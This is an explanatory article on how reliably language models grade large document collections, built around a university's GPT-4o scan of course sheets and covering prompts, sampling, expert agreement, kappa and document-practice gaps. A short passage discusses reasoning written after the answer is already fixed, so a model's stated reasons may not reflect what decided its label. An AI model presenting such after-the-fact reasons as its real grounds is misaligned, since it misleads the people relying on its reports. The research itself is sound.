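# How reliable are language models at grading large collections of documents? Missing evidence, hallucination and changing results

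## How a language model grades documents from their text

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a computer program that takes text and calculates which words are likely to come next. If the text is a document with a list of categories attached, the next words can be the name of a category, so the model can be used to sort documents. Universities, government agencies and researchers now use models this way on collections too large for people to read. The collection is called the corpus. The written categories and criteria are the rubric, and the category that the model assigns to a document is its label, or grade. A run is one complete pass over a document or over the corpus.

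### The course scan at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel

In early 2025, the AI4Education team at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), a Belgian university with about 24,000 students, had a language model grade 4,684 course information sheets covering the university's bachelor's and master's programmes. By then a student could get a plausible essay from a chatbot in a minute, and the university wanted to know which courses still gave marks for unsupervised work of that kind. Reading the catalogue by hand would have taken months. *Scalable Classification of Course Information Sheets Using Large Language Models* (Verbeken, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) describes the project.

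A course information sheet is a public web page with the learning objectives, teaching methods and form of assessment of one course. The shortest have about 200 words and the longest more than 2,000. Some give the exact percentage that each piece of work contributes to the mark, others only describe a philosophy of assessment, and some never mention AI. The team's rubric had three grades for the risk that students use generative AI unsupervised:

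- Low risk: assessment takes place mainly under supervision, or the course has clear AI rules built into it.
- Potential risk: students do some of the work unsupervised and without clear AI rules, but it carries limited weight.
- Clear risk: a significant part of the assessment is unsupervised and the sheet has no explicit AI rules, or it has rules and no way to verify that students follow them.

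The model was OpenAI's GPT-4o at its default settings. For each course, it produced a report with a grade, reasons, questions for the lecturers and recommendations. Staff read about 1% of the reports, and the team then emailed the reports to the teaching teams of the 4,281 courses for which it had an address. The emails were meant to make lecturers reconsider their assessments and carried no penalty.

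In this first year, 2,824 sheets (60.3%) came out as Clear risk, 713 (15.2%) as Potential risk and 1,147 (24.5%) as Low risk. In an interview on VUB's website, Steven Van Luchene, the head of educational support, says the same scan found 54% of courses to be at risk, which matches neither Clear risk alone nor Clear and Potential risk together. Neither source explains the difference. The team scanned the next year's catalogue in July 2025.

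### From web page to prompt

One of the sheets is for a four-credit course in psychology and behavioural medicine. Under assessment, it lists a written examination worth 100% of the mark.

A script first has to extract the text from the web page. VUB's script used BeautifulSoup, a Python library that separates a page's words from its formatting code, and had to handle special characters, nested elements and fields that some sheets lacked. The model receives only the extracted text, so if the script drops the assessment field, the model gets the same input as for a sheet that never had one.

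The text then goes into a prompt. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) distinguishes the system prompt, which holds the task and the rubric and stays the same for every document, from the user prompt, which holds the document. VUB's system prompt is long, and the team revised it five times against 30 sheets that the team had graded by hand. Two of its rules determine the psychology course's grade. The model may assume that written exams take place on campus, and a course whose mark depends largely on exams should not get Clear risk. The psychology course should therefore be graded Low risk. The assumption that students sit the exam on campus comes from the prompt, since the printed excerpt of the sheet has nothing about where they sit it.

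In an invented example, a course has an 80% exam and a 20% essay that students write at home, and its sheet doesn't mention AI. Under one rule in the prompt, the course is a Clear risk because the sheet doesn't mention AI and students might use it unsupervised, but the rule about exams excludes that grade. Another line allows Low risk for minor issues, and the rubric's definitions point to Potential risk, so a person given these instructions would also hesitate over the grade.

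### From probabilities to a label

What the model has in place of hesitation is a set of probabilities. It works in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. From the prompt and the sheet it computes a long list of numbers, $h$, that captures patterns in the text. Every token $t_i$ in its vocabulary has a list of weights, $w_i$, left over from training. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives that token a score, $z_i$, and a formula called the softmax converts all the scores into probabilities:

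$$P(t_i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Fang and colleagues describe next-token prediction to social scientists as a very large logistic regression, in which the model computes its own predictors and the possible outcomes are all the tokens in the vocabulary instead of two classes. The temperature, $T$, controls how randomly the model picks among the likely next tokens. A temperature of 1 leaves the token scores unchanged.

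Suppose that for the invented course the scores at the point where the grade belongs are 2 for "Clear", 1 for "Potential" and 0 for "Low", and that every other token is too unlikely to matter. The chances of each grade are then:

| Temperature | Clear | Potential | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 1.5 | 56% | 29% | 15% |

The software picks the label by drawing one token at random according to these probabilities. At a temperature of 1, one request in three would give this course a grade other than Clear risk. For the psychology course, one grade probably has a probability close to 1, so almost every request would return it.

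Temperature can be set from 0 to 2, and low values make the output more focused, according to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for programmers who use its models. VUB fixed neither the temperature nor the seed (the starting number for the random draws). A low temperature would have made most grades easier to reproduce but no better, because it only favours the grade that was already most probable, and that grade can be wrong. Users cannot choose the temperature of some newer models. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had to run GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the models they tested, at 1.0.

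OpenAI's interface has an option that returns these probabilities, as logarithms, for each output token, though not every model supports every option. An institution could use them to record that a sheet was 67% Clear and 24% Potential. VUB's pipeline kept the chosen category and the text of the report.

### Grade first or reasons first

A model generates its output one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. VUB's prompt requires every report to open with the overall score. GPT-4o does not generate hidden reasoning before it answers, so it produced the grade from the sheet and the prompt alone, then wrote the reasons as a continuation of a text that already contained the grade. The explanation a lecturer received for a Clear risk grade therefore cannot have led to that grade.

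The other way is to have the model generate its reasoning first and the label last. A prompt can ask for this, and so-called reasoning models do it by default, in text that the user often does not see. The label then depends on which reasoning $r$ the model happened to generate for document $d$:

$$P(\text{label} \mid d) = \sum_r P(r \mid d)\, P(\text{label} \mid d, r)$$

Writing the reasoning first moves uncertainty from the grade to the reasoning. In the one-step case, the label probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 percent show the uncertainty directly. If the model has just written three sentences about the unsupervised essay, "Clear" may follow with near certainty, even though another request would have produced three sentences about the exam and then "Low". The probability of the label token no longer reveals much about how doubtful the case is.

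The order in which a model gives its score and its reasons can change the score considerably. In *LLM as a Scorer* (2024), a 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 25 sets of dialogues ten times each. The mean score was 5.34 when the reasons came first and 3.26 when the score came first, although the reasons were similar.

It is less clear whether models grade more accurately when they give their reasoning before the verdict or after it. Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, gave models 1,000 items from finance, law and biomedicine that experts had already labelled. GPT-4o was right on 67.8% when it answered directly and 67.4% when it reasoned first, and the three other models in that comparison scored 1.4 to 1.7 points lower when they reasoned first. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, found that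 giving the verdict before a critique was the most accurate option in five of eight settings, and that giving a verdict with no critique was the most repeatable. But they tested only two small models, and their reference labels came from three larger models instead of people. Neither study settles which order is better for a current model reading Dutch course sheets, but testing both orders on sheets that experts have already graded would.

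Even when a model writes its reasons before the label, they may not be what decided it. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, separated the effect of the reasoning text from the model's own leanings. The text accounted for 99% of the variation in whether the final answer was right, while the ranking of the remaining options mostly followed the leanings. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) covers the opposite case, in which the answer is fixed before the model starts writing its reasoning. A reader of a VUB report can use the reasons to find the relevant lines of the sheet, which determine whether the grade is right.

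### From report to table

To count grades, a second script has to find the label in each report and put it in a row next to the course code. This is awkward when the model writes free text. Fang and colleagues mention that a model asked for a score from 0 to 2 may write "two" or a whole sentence containing the number. At VUB, the model also had to translate the grade into the language of the course, so the same category could appear in Dutch or English, and occasionally in Spanish.

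Models also invent categories. In *Order from Chaos* (Kamen, 2025), ten models sorted 8,660 texts using a list of 690 categories. They were explicitly told not to use any others, but between 0.7% and 5.9% of the categories they returned were not on the list. Structured output, a setting that forces the answer into a fixed form such as one of three permitted words, prevents this problem and removes most of the parsing, but it does not prevent the model from choosing the wrong grade.

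### What a stronger model can and cannot fix

GPT-4o is an old model by late 2026. OpenAI will shut down two of its dated versions on 14 January 2027 and recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. Switching to a newer model might fix some of the problems at VUB. In the full scan, GPT-4o treated all off-campus activity as high risk, including internships with a mentor and a signed learning agreement, and it sometimes graded laboratory courses by a minor written component. A model that reads more carefully could grade these courses correctly where the sheet describes the supervision.

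But many internship sheets barely describe it, and no model can find a mentor the sheet never mentions. A better model also cannot determine which of two conflicting rules the university meant. Fang and colleagues argue that the clarity of the categories, the amount of information in the text and the agreement among human experts often limit performance more than the model's capacity does.

Tests on recent models have found similar results. Rao and Callison-Burch gave 5,003 grading decisions to three inexpensive language models and to Jev, a classifier-like system that returns only probabilities over the permitted answers. On all seven test sets with graded scales, the systems agreed with each other more than with the human labels. For the errors Jev made with the most confidence, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with 50.3% expected if their errors were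 independent. Using more reasoning effort or the same companies' more expensive models did not change the overall pattern.

Some of those errors may come from the labels. The human raters worked from each test set's original instructions, while the models worked from rewritten rubrics, and the raters may also have followed unwritten conventions. This offers an institution little reassurance, because its own experts have unwritten conventions too. It also means that a second model's agreement is weak evidence that the first was right.

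### Repeatable and wrong

Judging a grader takes a few standard measures. Suppose that experts grade 100 sheets and the model grades the same 100, with Potential and Low risk merged into "not Clear" (the numbers are invented):

| | Model: Clear | Model: not Clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: Clear | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Experts: not Clear | 28 | 42 | 70 |
| Total | 52 | 48 | 100 |

Prevalence is the true share of documents in the category, here 30%. Sensitivity is the share of the true Clear sheets that the model labels Clear, here 24 out of 30, or 80%. Specificity is the share of the other sheets that the model does not label Clear, here 42 out of 70, or 60%.

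If a second run of the model gives the same 100 labels, its reliability is perfect, because reliability is whether repeated measurement of the same document gives the same label. But 34 of the labels are still wrong, so validity, which is whether a label is right about what the institution wants to know, is poor. This happens when a grader consistently follows a bad rule. For example, if the 28 false alarms are all supervised internships and the model treats every off-campus placement as unsupervised, it will make the same mistakes on every run. Random errors, such as those from sampling at a high temperature, mainly damage reliability, and averaging over several runs can reduce these errors.

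Prevalence also affects how likely a Clear risk grade is to be correct. In the table, 28 of the 52 teaching teams that get a warning should not have got one. If 80 out of 100 sheets deserved the grade, the same grader would flag 72, and only 8 of those would be false alarms.

All these figures depend on what the experts looked at. If they graded from the sheets, the table measures how well the model reads sheets, but VUB wanted to know about courses. Several steps separate a course from the university's statistics. A document describes the practice, the model receives text from that document and assigns a label, and the labels are totalled for the corpus.

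Each link can fail on its own. The psychology lecturers might replace their exam with a take-home paper and forget to update the sheet, and a flawless grader would still report Low risk. The script might drop the assessment field from an accurate sheet, or the model might give a complete text the wrong grade. The total can be far off even when most labels are right, as in the table, which has 52 sheets where the experts found 30. It can also be exactly right when many labels are wrong, because missed sheets and false alarms cancel out in the count. With ten of each, the total is correct, but twenty teaching teams have received the wrong email.

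## Agreement with expert labels, and why a small pilot overstates it

Measuring how often a model's grades are right requires qualified people to grade some of the same documents. The category they assign to a document is its expert label, and the model's agreement with the experts is the share of these documents to which it assigns the same category. VUB's team measured this agreement on a pilot of 30 course sheets before the full scan.

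The team settled on one grade for each sheet. It then ran the model on all 30, looked for patterns in the mismatches, changed the prompt and ran the model again. Verbeken and colleagues report five rounds:

| Round | Matches out of 30 | Main problem | Change to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 (63%) | Too many internships graded Clear risk | Clearer criteria for supervision |
| 2 | 21 (70%) | Practical work given the wrong weight | Guidance on shares of the mark |
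| 3 | 23 (77%) | Dutch and English mixed up | Stricter language rules |
| 4 | 25 (83%) | Too much caution | Revised criteria for Low risk |
| 5 | 26 (87%) | Borderline cases | None |

The target was 85%. The team stopped at 26 out of 30, the lowest score that could meet the target, since 25 out of 30 is 83%.

A score from 30 sheets is imprecise. Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval for a share $\hat p$ measured on $n$ documents, with $z = 1.96$:

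$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 26 out of 30, the interval runs from about 70% to 95%. Across 4,684 sheets, that would mean roughly 250 to 1,400 grades that differ from what the experts would have given. Even this wide range assumes that the 30 sheets were drawn at random and used only once, but the team picked them for variety and used them in every round.

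### Tuning and testing on the same sheets

Choosing the prompt that scores best on a small sample favours prompts that were lucky on that sample. Suppose five prompts would each grade 80% of the catalogue correctly and their errors are unrelated. On 30 sheets, each would get 24 right on average, but the best of the five would average 26.4, or 88%. Fang and colleagues call this the winner's curse. Five versions of one prompt share many of their errors, so luck probably raised the best score by less at VUB. But the team also revised the prompt in response to the sheets the model had just graded wrongly, and a rule that corrects those grades may do little for other sheets.

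Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, measured how much of such an improvement carries over to new documents. They had GPT-5 rewrite prompts for two smaller models. One task was to decide whether a statement counts as hearsay under US law. GPT-5 worked from 50 examples, and the score on 25 of them decided which prompt to keep. GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy on those 25 rose from 76% to 96%. On 49 examples not used in tuning, it went from 35 correct answers to 36. Although the total rose by only one, 13 answers changed, seven from wrong to right and six from right to wrong.

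In a separate check on the same task, they gave GPT-5 the test examples as feedback, which is close to what VUB did with its pilot. The smaller model then got 61 of 64 right, compared with 47 when GPT-5 had not seen those examples. The effect was milder on most tasks. Over 17 rewritten prompts, the average gain was 7.9 percentage points on the examples used for choosing and 5.2 on new ones, which means much of the improvement carried over to new examples.

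Tuning on few examples can also make a prompt worse. In *MAGE* (2026), prompts that an automatic optimiser had tuned on 30 examples scored 34.0% on the test, compared with 62.4% for the original prompt. Such a large drop is unlikely at VUB, where people wrote fairly general rules, but it would not have been visible in the pilot.

The solution is a held-out set of labelled documents that nobody uses until the prompt is final. Fang and colleagues recommend using 10–20% of the labelled documents to develop prompts, 40–60% to choose among them and 20–30% for one final test. If the team changes the prompt after seeing the final test result, it needs a new test set.

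With 30 sheets, this split would leave six to nine for the test. That is far too few, so an institution has to label more documents. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), which used a model to extract information from research papers, refined its prompts on 26 papers and tested them on 125 others. It then reported the model's answers only for questions on which accuracy was above 75%. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc, 2024) considers 100 to 200 documents typical for a reliable assessment. If a model matched the experts on 174 of 200 held-out sheets, again 87%, the interval would shrink to between 82% and 91%.

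Small sets also make it hard to tell prompts apart. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts tied at 16 out of 24 during development and then differed by more than 8 percentage points on 120 held-out examples.

### Internships, practical courses and the choice of sheets

Verbeken and colleagues report that GPT-4o's pattern of errors on supervised internships and practical courses appeared only at scale, because such courses were rare in the pilot but common in the catalogue, particularly in health sciences and education.

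The team's own table complicates this account, because it shows that internships were the main problem in the first round and practical work in the second. The team had already changed the prompt to deal with both errors. It also chose GPT-4o over two other models partly because GPT-4o was better at telling internships from independent work. Both decisions relied on the few such sheets in the pilot, and the errors came back in the full scan. A held-out set with enough internships could have revealed the remaining errors before the emails went out.

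A random pilot of 30 might have contained no internships at all. Suppose that a type of document makes up 2% of the corpus, which at VUB would be 94 courses. Each random draw misses it with probability 0.98, so the chance that all 30 draws miss it is

$$0.98^{30} \approx 0.55$$

More than half of such pilots would include no sheets of this type. A pilot would need 149 random sheets to have a 95% chance of including even one, and one sheet gives almost no information about how often the model gets that type wrong.

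VUB avoided part of this problem by choosing sheets from different disciplines, in Dutch and English, with exams, papers, practical work and internships. A diverse pilot is good for finding errors, but its agreement figure does not estimate agreement across the catalogue, because the team chose the mix of sheets. If the team had replaced five internships with five exam courses, the same model and prompt would probably have scored higher.

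A stratified sample combines the strengths of both. The institution divides the corpus into groups, draws at random within each group and weights the results by the groups' real sizes. Say that internships and practical courses make up 10% of a catalogue, and that the team tests 100 of them and 100 other courses. If the model matches the experts on 50% of the first group and 90% of the second, the raw score is 70%, but the estimate for the catalogue is

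$$0.1 \times 50\% + 0.9 \times 90\% = 86\%$$

The team also learns that the model is useless for one course in ten, which it couldn't tell from the 86% figure alone. At VUB, searching for *stage*, the Dutch word for internship, would have found many of the course sheets for such a group.

### Agreement beyond chance

Agreement can flatter a grader even on a perfectly drawn sample. If experts put 90 of 100 sheets in Clear risk, a program that ignores the text and always answers "Clear" agrees with them 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

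$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each category. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The program that always answers "Clear" has an observed agreement of 0.9 and a chance agreement of $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$, so its kappa is 0.

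For the invented grader in the previous section, the experts labelled 30 of 100 sheets Clear, the model labelled 52 Clear, and they agreed on 66 sheets. Chance agreement is $0.30 \times 0.52 + 0.70 \times 0.48 = 0.492$, which gives

$$\kappa = \frac{0.66 - 0.492}{1 - 0.492} \approx 0.33$$

The model's agreement was a third of the way from chance to perfect. VUB's 87% is the share of grades that matched exactly. If the team and the model had both used the three grades in the same proportions as the full scan, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would have been about 0.76. That is respectable, but the hand-picked pilot may have had a different mix of grades.

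The gap between raw agreement and kappa can be much larger in practice. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compared the stage at which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models failed in 7,763 cases of commercial recommendation. The classifications agreed in 95.1% of cases, but about 96% of each provider's failures were at the same stage. Chance alone would therefore have produced 93.0% agreement, and kappa was only 0.29.

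Kappa can also make agreement look worse than it is. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two sets of ratings of legal summaries matched exactly in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11. When nearly all ratings are the same, the agreement expected by chance is so close to the observed agreement that a few documents can change kappa greatly. It is therefore safest to publish the full table of counts, so that readers can calculate agreement, kappa, sensitivity and specificity themselves. For ordered grades such as VUB's, a weighted kappa penalises confusing Clear with Low risk more than confusing Clear with Potential risk.

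### Experts make mistakes and disagree

Agreement and kappa measure how closely the model matches the experts, whether or not the experts are right. Cheng and colleagues distinguish the model's agreement with the human reference from its agreement with the truth, which nobody observes directly. Suppose there are two categories, and the model and the experts are each right on 90% of sheets. If their errors are unrelated, they match on $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$ of sheets, which understates the model's accuracy. If they make exactly the same errors, they match on 100%, which overstates it.

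Errors in the reference labels matter most when the model is good. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*, Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026) tested models on 318 English clauses that a researcher had already classified. The best run differed from the researcher's labels on six clauses. When they checked those labels, they found two that were wrong and 15 that were debatable. They suggest treating a model's accuracy as agreement between two annotators, which seems right for a score as high as 98%.

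Many projects have several people label each document and take the majority view, which helps only if their errors are unrelated. In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) simulated 50,000 documents, some of which were hard for everyone to label. They then used the labels to estimate the relationship between a category and another characteristic, where the true coefficient was 1. Estimates based on the model's labels, one human coder's labels or a majority vote were too low by 0.41 to 0.85. The majority vote was much more accurate for estimating the share of documents in a category, with an average error below one percentage point.

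Their remedy is to have an expert re-examine a random sample of the human labels, drawn with known probabilities. Documents on which the coders disagree should be more likely to be selected, but the expert must also check some on which they agree, because errors the coders share would otherwise go unnoticed. At VUB, two people could have graded each test sheet separately, and a third could have reviewed the disagreements and one in ten of the matches. This assumes that the expert applies the intended standard correctly.

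The people who supply the reference labels should not see the model's grade first. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that using labels from people who had seen the model's suggestions significantly inflated its measured performance, even after review by several people. VUB checked 1% of the reports before sending them, but each report opened with a grade, so the check has the same weakness as a test of the grades.

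Some disagreements involve no mistake at all. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, define the ambiguity of a rule by how much people disagree when they apply it to concrete cases. One of their examples is a rule that students cannot use AI for their homework, applied to a student who uses AI to quiz herself on the course material. If $\bar x$ is the average judgement that the rule permits a case, from 0 to 1, disagreement on that case is

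$$d = 4\bar x(1 - \bar x)$$

The measure is 0 when everyone agrees, 0.36 when nine out of ten do, and 1 when they split evenly. It is also 1 when every person is individually undecided, but it can separate this case from an even split. This is useful for a rubric because the two cases need different fixes. If each grader is unsure about a sheet, more information about the course may help. If the graders are sure but contradict each other, the university has to decide what it means by a "significant" part of the assessment.

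Cheng and colleagues found that making guidelines more precise over several rounds raised kappa between models and people by 0.1 to 0.5 on six tasks, compared with a first draft. Sheets whose grades change between repeated runs are useful for those revisions. But precise wording has limits. Dong and colleagues cite a study in which different executors of the same written principles agreed only 73% of the time.

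### Comparing the model with human graders

If experts disagree, it seems unfair to expect a model to be perfect. The university's alternative to GPT-4o was a group of busy people reading thousands of sheets, and they would have made mistakes too. On this view, whether 87% is good depends on how people would have done on the same sheets. The model would look like a competent member of the team if colleagues working separately agreed on 80% of the sheets, but like the weakest member if they agreed on 97%.

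The objection is sound, but VUB's consensus labels cannot settle it. Comparing the model with individual people requires separate labels from several people who worked from the same text and rubric as the model. Scoring each person against the consensus would also be unfair to the model, because the person helped form that consensus and the model did not.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) introduced a statistical test of whether a model can replace a human annotator. A later version, *AltRA-Test* (2026), works even if different people labelled different documents. It repeatedly draws a sample of documents with several human labels each, replaces one of those labels with the model's, and compares agreement within the mixed panel to agreement among the humans alone. The model passes if the mixed panel's agreement is not meaningfully lower. About 100 documents are often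 enough for the test. Models passed in about half of the real-world setups, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

How well a model compares with humans also depends on which humans take part. When Tichý and colleagues had two people identify medieval English nouns, an experienced postgraduate student was right on 93% and a professor on 99%. The best models exceeded 99%, well above the student and about level with the professor.

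Passing such a test shows that the model reproduces what the human graders' judgments have in common, including any mistakes they share. The test also averages over documents, so it can miss errors concentrated in one type. A person who misunderstands internships misgrades only the sheets in their own pile, but a model that makes the same mistake repeats it across the whole catalogue. A random test of 100 sheets would include only about two of a type that makes up 2% of the corpus, so a model could get every sheet of that type wrong and still pass.

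## When the document differs from the practice it describes

Suppose a VUB lecturer explains in her first class which uses of AI she allows, reads her students' drafts and questions each student about the final paper. Under assessment, her course information sheet lists only a paper worth 100% of the mark. Under VUB's prompt, this sheet is a Clear risk because students write the paper at home and the sheet has no AI rules. An expert using the same sheet and rubric would choose the same grade as the model, and both would be wrong about the course.

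The grounding gap is the difference between what a document says and the practice that readers take it to describe. Verbeken and colleagues list it first among the limits of their method, noting that a course can handle AI very well and still be rated "Clear risk" because its sheet is poor.

A grounding gap is easy to confuse with two model errors, misreading and hallucination. If the lecturer's sheet had described the drafts and the questioning, and the model had still graded it Clear risk, the model would have misread the sheet. A hallucination is a statement about the document that the document does not support, such as a claim in the report that the paper counts for 40% of the mark. Anyone can catch either error by comparing the report with the sheet, but to discover a grounding gap, somebody has to find out what happens in the course.

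### Why a better model cannot close the gap

The argument assumes that the label depends only on the document's text, the prompt, the model and any random draw, and that only the text can carry information about how this lecturer teaches. It also assumes that different practices can produce the same text. For example, a lecturer with careful AI rules and a lecturer with none can both write "paper (100%)". The model then has to treat their sheets alike, and if the courses deserve different grades, no label can be right for both.

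This puts a ceiling on accuracy. Let $P(x)$ be the share of documents with text of kind $x$, and let $P(y \mid x)$ be the share of those documents for which the true state of the practice is $y$. The best a grader can do is to give all documents of one kind the label that fits the most common true state among them, so the highest possible accuracy about practice is

$$A_{\max} = \sum_x P(x)\, \max_y P(y \mid x)$$

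Varying the labels at random does not help, because the grader's accuracy on one kind of text is then an average of the shares of the different states, which cannot be larger than the largest share.

Suppose 100 sheets list an unsupervised paper and don't mention AI, but 60 of the courses do have AI rules in class. A grader that always answers "has rules" would grade 60 courses correctly, and one that tosses a coin would average 50. VUB's prompt instructs the model to treat this kind of silence as Clear risk, which amounts to always answering "no rules", so a model that followed it perfectly would grade only 40 correctly. Assuming that the rules exist would be more accurate but less useful, because it would miss all 40 courses without rules, which are the ones the university was looking for.

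The same calculation works for a whole catalogue. These numbers are invented too:

| Text of the sheet | Sheets | Courses that have AI rules | Best label | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describes AI rules | 400 | 360 | Has rules | 360 |
| Does not mention AI | 500 | 300 | Has rules | 300 |
| States that there are no AI rules | 100 | 20 | No rules | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 680 | | 740 |

No human or model grading from the sheets alone could be right about more than 74% of these courses. If the experts also graded from the sheets, a model could agree with them on all 1,000 courses and still be wrong about at least 260.

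Silent sheets still differ in their titles, disciplines and lecturers' names, and a stronger model might use these differences as clues. Suppose that 40 of the 100 silent sheets are from computer science and 36 of those courses have rules, while only 24 of the other 60 courses do. A grader that used this pattern could answer "has rules" for computer science and "no rules" for the rest, and would be right about 36 + 36 = 72 courses instead of 60. The ceiling rises because the grader has split one kind of text into two. But it would be hard to justify a grade to a history lecturer by saying that historians seldom set AI rules, and the ceiling still applies within each group. Letting the model look up the course on Canvas, the university's learning platform, would probably help more, although this second document can also differ from what happens in class.

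### What a document can still show

Text can be quite informative even with a ceiling of 74%, and some parts of it can be much more informative than others. The 2009 review *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* collected studies that compared medical records with recordings or direct observation of the same visits. In one study, the records mentioned advice to stop smoking in only 31% of the visits in which the doctor gave it (the sensitivity), and correctly omitted it in 99% of the visits in which the doctor did not (the specificity). These figures describe the records themselves, before any model reads them.

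Suppose doctors give the advice in half of 1,000 visits. The record would then mention it in 155 visits where it happened and in 5 where it did not, so a mention is right 97% of the time. The other 840 records don't mention the advice, but the doctor gave it in 345 of those visits (41%). A grader could therefore trust a mention, but a missing mention is only weak evidence that the advice wasn't given. For blood pressure, the same study found a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 93%, so a missing entry is stronger evidence that a routine measurement wasn't taken than that a conversation didn't happen.

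Sometimes the document is itself the thing being graded. A lawyer who asks whether a contract contains a termination clause needs only the contract. Saudi Arabia's data protection law requires companies to tell customers about certain rights, normally in a privacy policy. *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* (Alashwali and Alhuzali, 2026) checked 100 online shops for four such items, including how long the shop keeps personal data and how customers can complain. Nine shops had no policy, 31 had a policy with none of the items, 29 declared some and 31 declared all four. GPT-5 agreed with the human analysts more than 80% of the time on three of the four questions, and in some overly long or badly organised policies it found declarations that people had missed. The grounding gap does not affect these results, but it would affect a study of whether the shops delete the data when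 they promise to.

Part of VUB's scan was of this type. According to the prompt, rules on generative AI must appear in the sheet under "additional information regarding assessment", so a sheet without them falls short of that requirement whatever the lecturer does in class. Verbeken and colleagues also describe course sheets as contractual documents that set expectations for students. The finding "This sheet gives students no AI rules" would have been correct for all 100 sheets without such rules in the example. The Clear risk grade included a second claim, that students could pass the course with unsupervised AI, and only that claim depends on what happens outside the sheet.

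### Why documents and practice diverge

Many documents, like VUB's internship sheets, are short. A lecturer who has already put detailed AI rules on Canvas, where students will look for them, has little reason to repeat them in the catalogue. Sheets also go out of date. VUB published its 2025–2026 sheets on 1 July, before the academic year started, so they described plans. If a lecturer changed the assignment in October, the sheet would no longer be accurate. A phrase such as "students receive continuous feedback" may only ever have described what the lecturer hoped to do.

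Other documents, such as privacy policies, are written for outsiders. *PrivPRISM* (2026) examined the code of about 5,000 Android games and found that their privacy policies listed many types of data that the code showed no sign of collecting. It suggests that developers declare more than they need to in order to get broad consent from users and reduce their future liability. A model that reads such a policy correctly will report practices that may not exist.

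Meyer and Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that many organisations adopt formal structures because their environment expects them. These structures bring legitimacy and resources, but the organisation keeps them separate from its everyday work. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. On this account, a gap between policy and practice can be useful to the organisation, so better record-keeping alone may not remove it.

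*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, a later review by Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, describes two variants that matter for grading. In symbolic adoption, an organisation has a policy but does not carry it out. In symbolic implementation, people carry out the policy, but it contributes little to the goal. For example, a university could put AI rules in every sheet and have lecturers read them aloud in every first class without changing how students write their papers. Even someone who visited the class would not be able to tell that the rules had no effect.

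Organisations can also follow a practice without having a written policy for it. Desai (2026), in *Decoupling in a Different Way*, predicted that organisations would avoid writing formal policies to support practices that outsiders can see for themselves, because a written policy raises expectations and makes the practice harder to drop. Data on community policing from a national panel of US law enforcement agencies supported this prediction, but not the related idea that powerful stakeholders could push agencies into adopting the policies. The lecturers in the example whose rules exist only in class may be doing something similar, since a rule in the catalogue commits them for a year.

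### Documents compared with observed practice

To measure the gap, researchers need a record of the practice that does not come from the document's author. Some of the most careful studies are in medicine. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019), observers followed nine emergency doctors in training through 180 patient visits at two US hospitals and made audio recordings. The doctors knew about the observers but believed the study was about how they spent their time.

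The team then compared the visits with the doctors' notes. For the review of symptoms, in which a doctor asks about one body system after another, the recordings confirmed 755 of 1,961 documented systems (38.5%). For physical examinations, observers confirmed 760 of the 1,429 documented systems whose examination they could have seen (53.2%). Much of the discrepancy in the review of symptoms came from a stock phrase stating that all other systems were negative, which the team counted as a claim to have covered all 14 systems. Without that phrase, the recordings confirmed 54.2% of documented systems.

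Here the mentions were unreliable, whereas for smoking advice the omissions were. The paper gives two likely reasons: American payment rules had tied reimbursement to documentation since 1995, and electronic records can fill in standard text automatically. The unsupported entries were concentrated where they mattered least to the patient. Among patients with abdominal, digestive or urinary complaints, 3 of 55 documented examinations of that region lacked support, compared with 27 of 33 documented examinations of the ears, nose and throat. Such a note might not mislead a doctor treating the patient, but it would mislead a model grading how thorough the examination was.

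The sample was small, and three of the twelve doctors originally observed withdrew their data after learning the study's real purpose. If they withdrew because their notes were worse, the true figures are lower. The counting rules also favored the doctors in doubtful cases.

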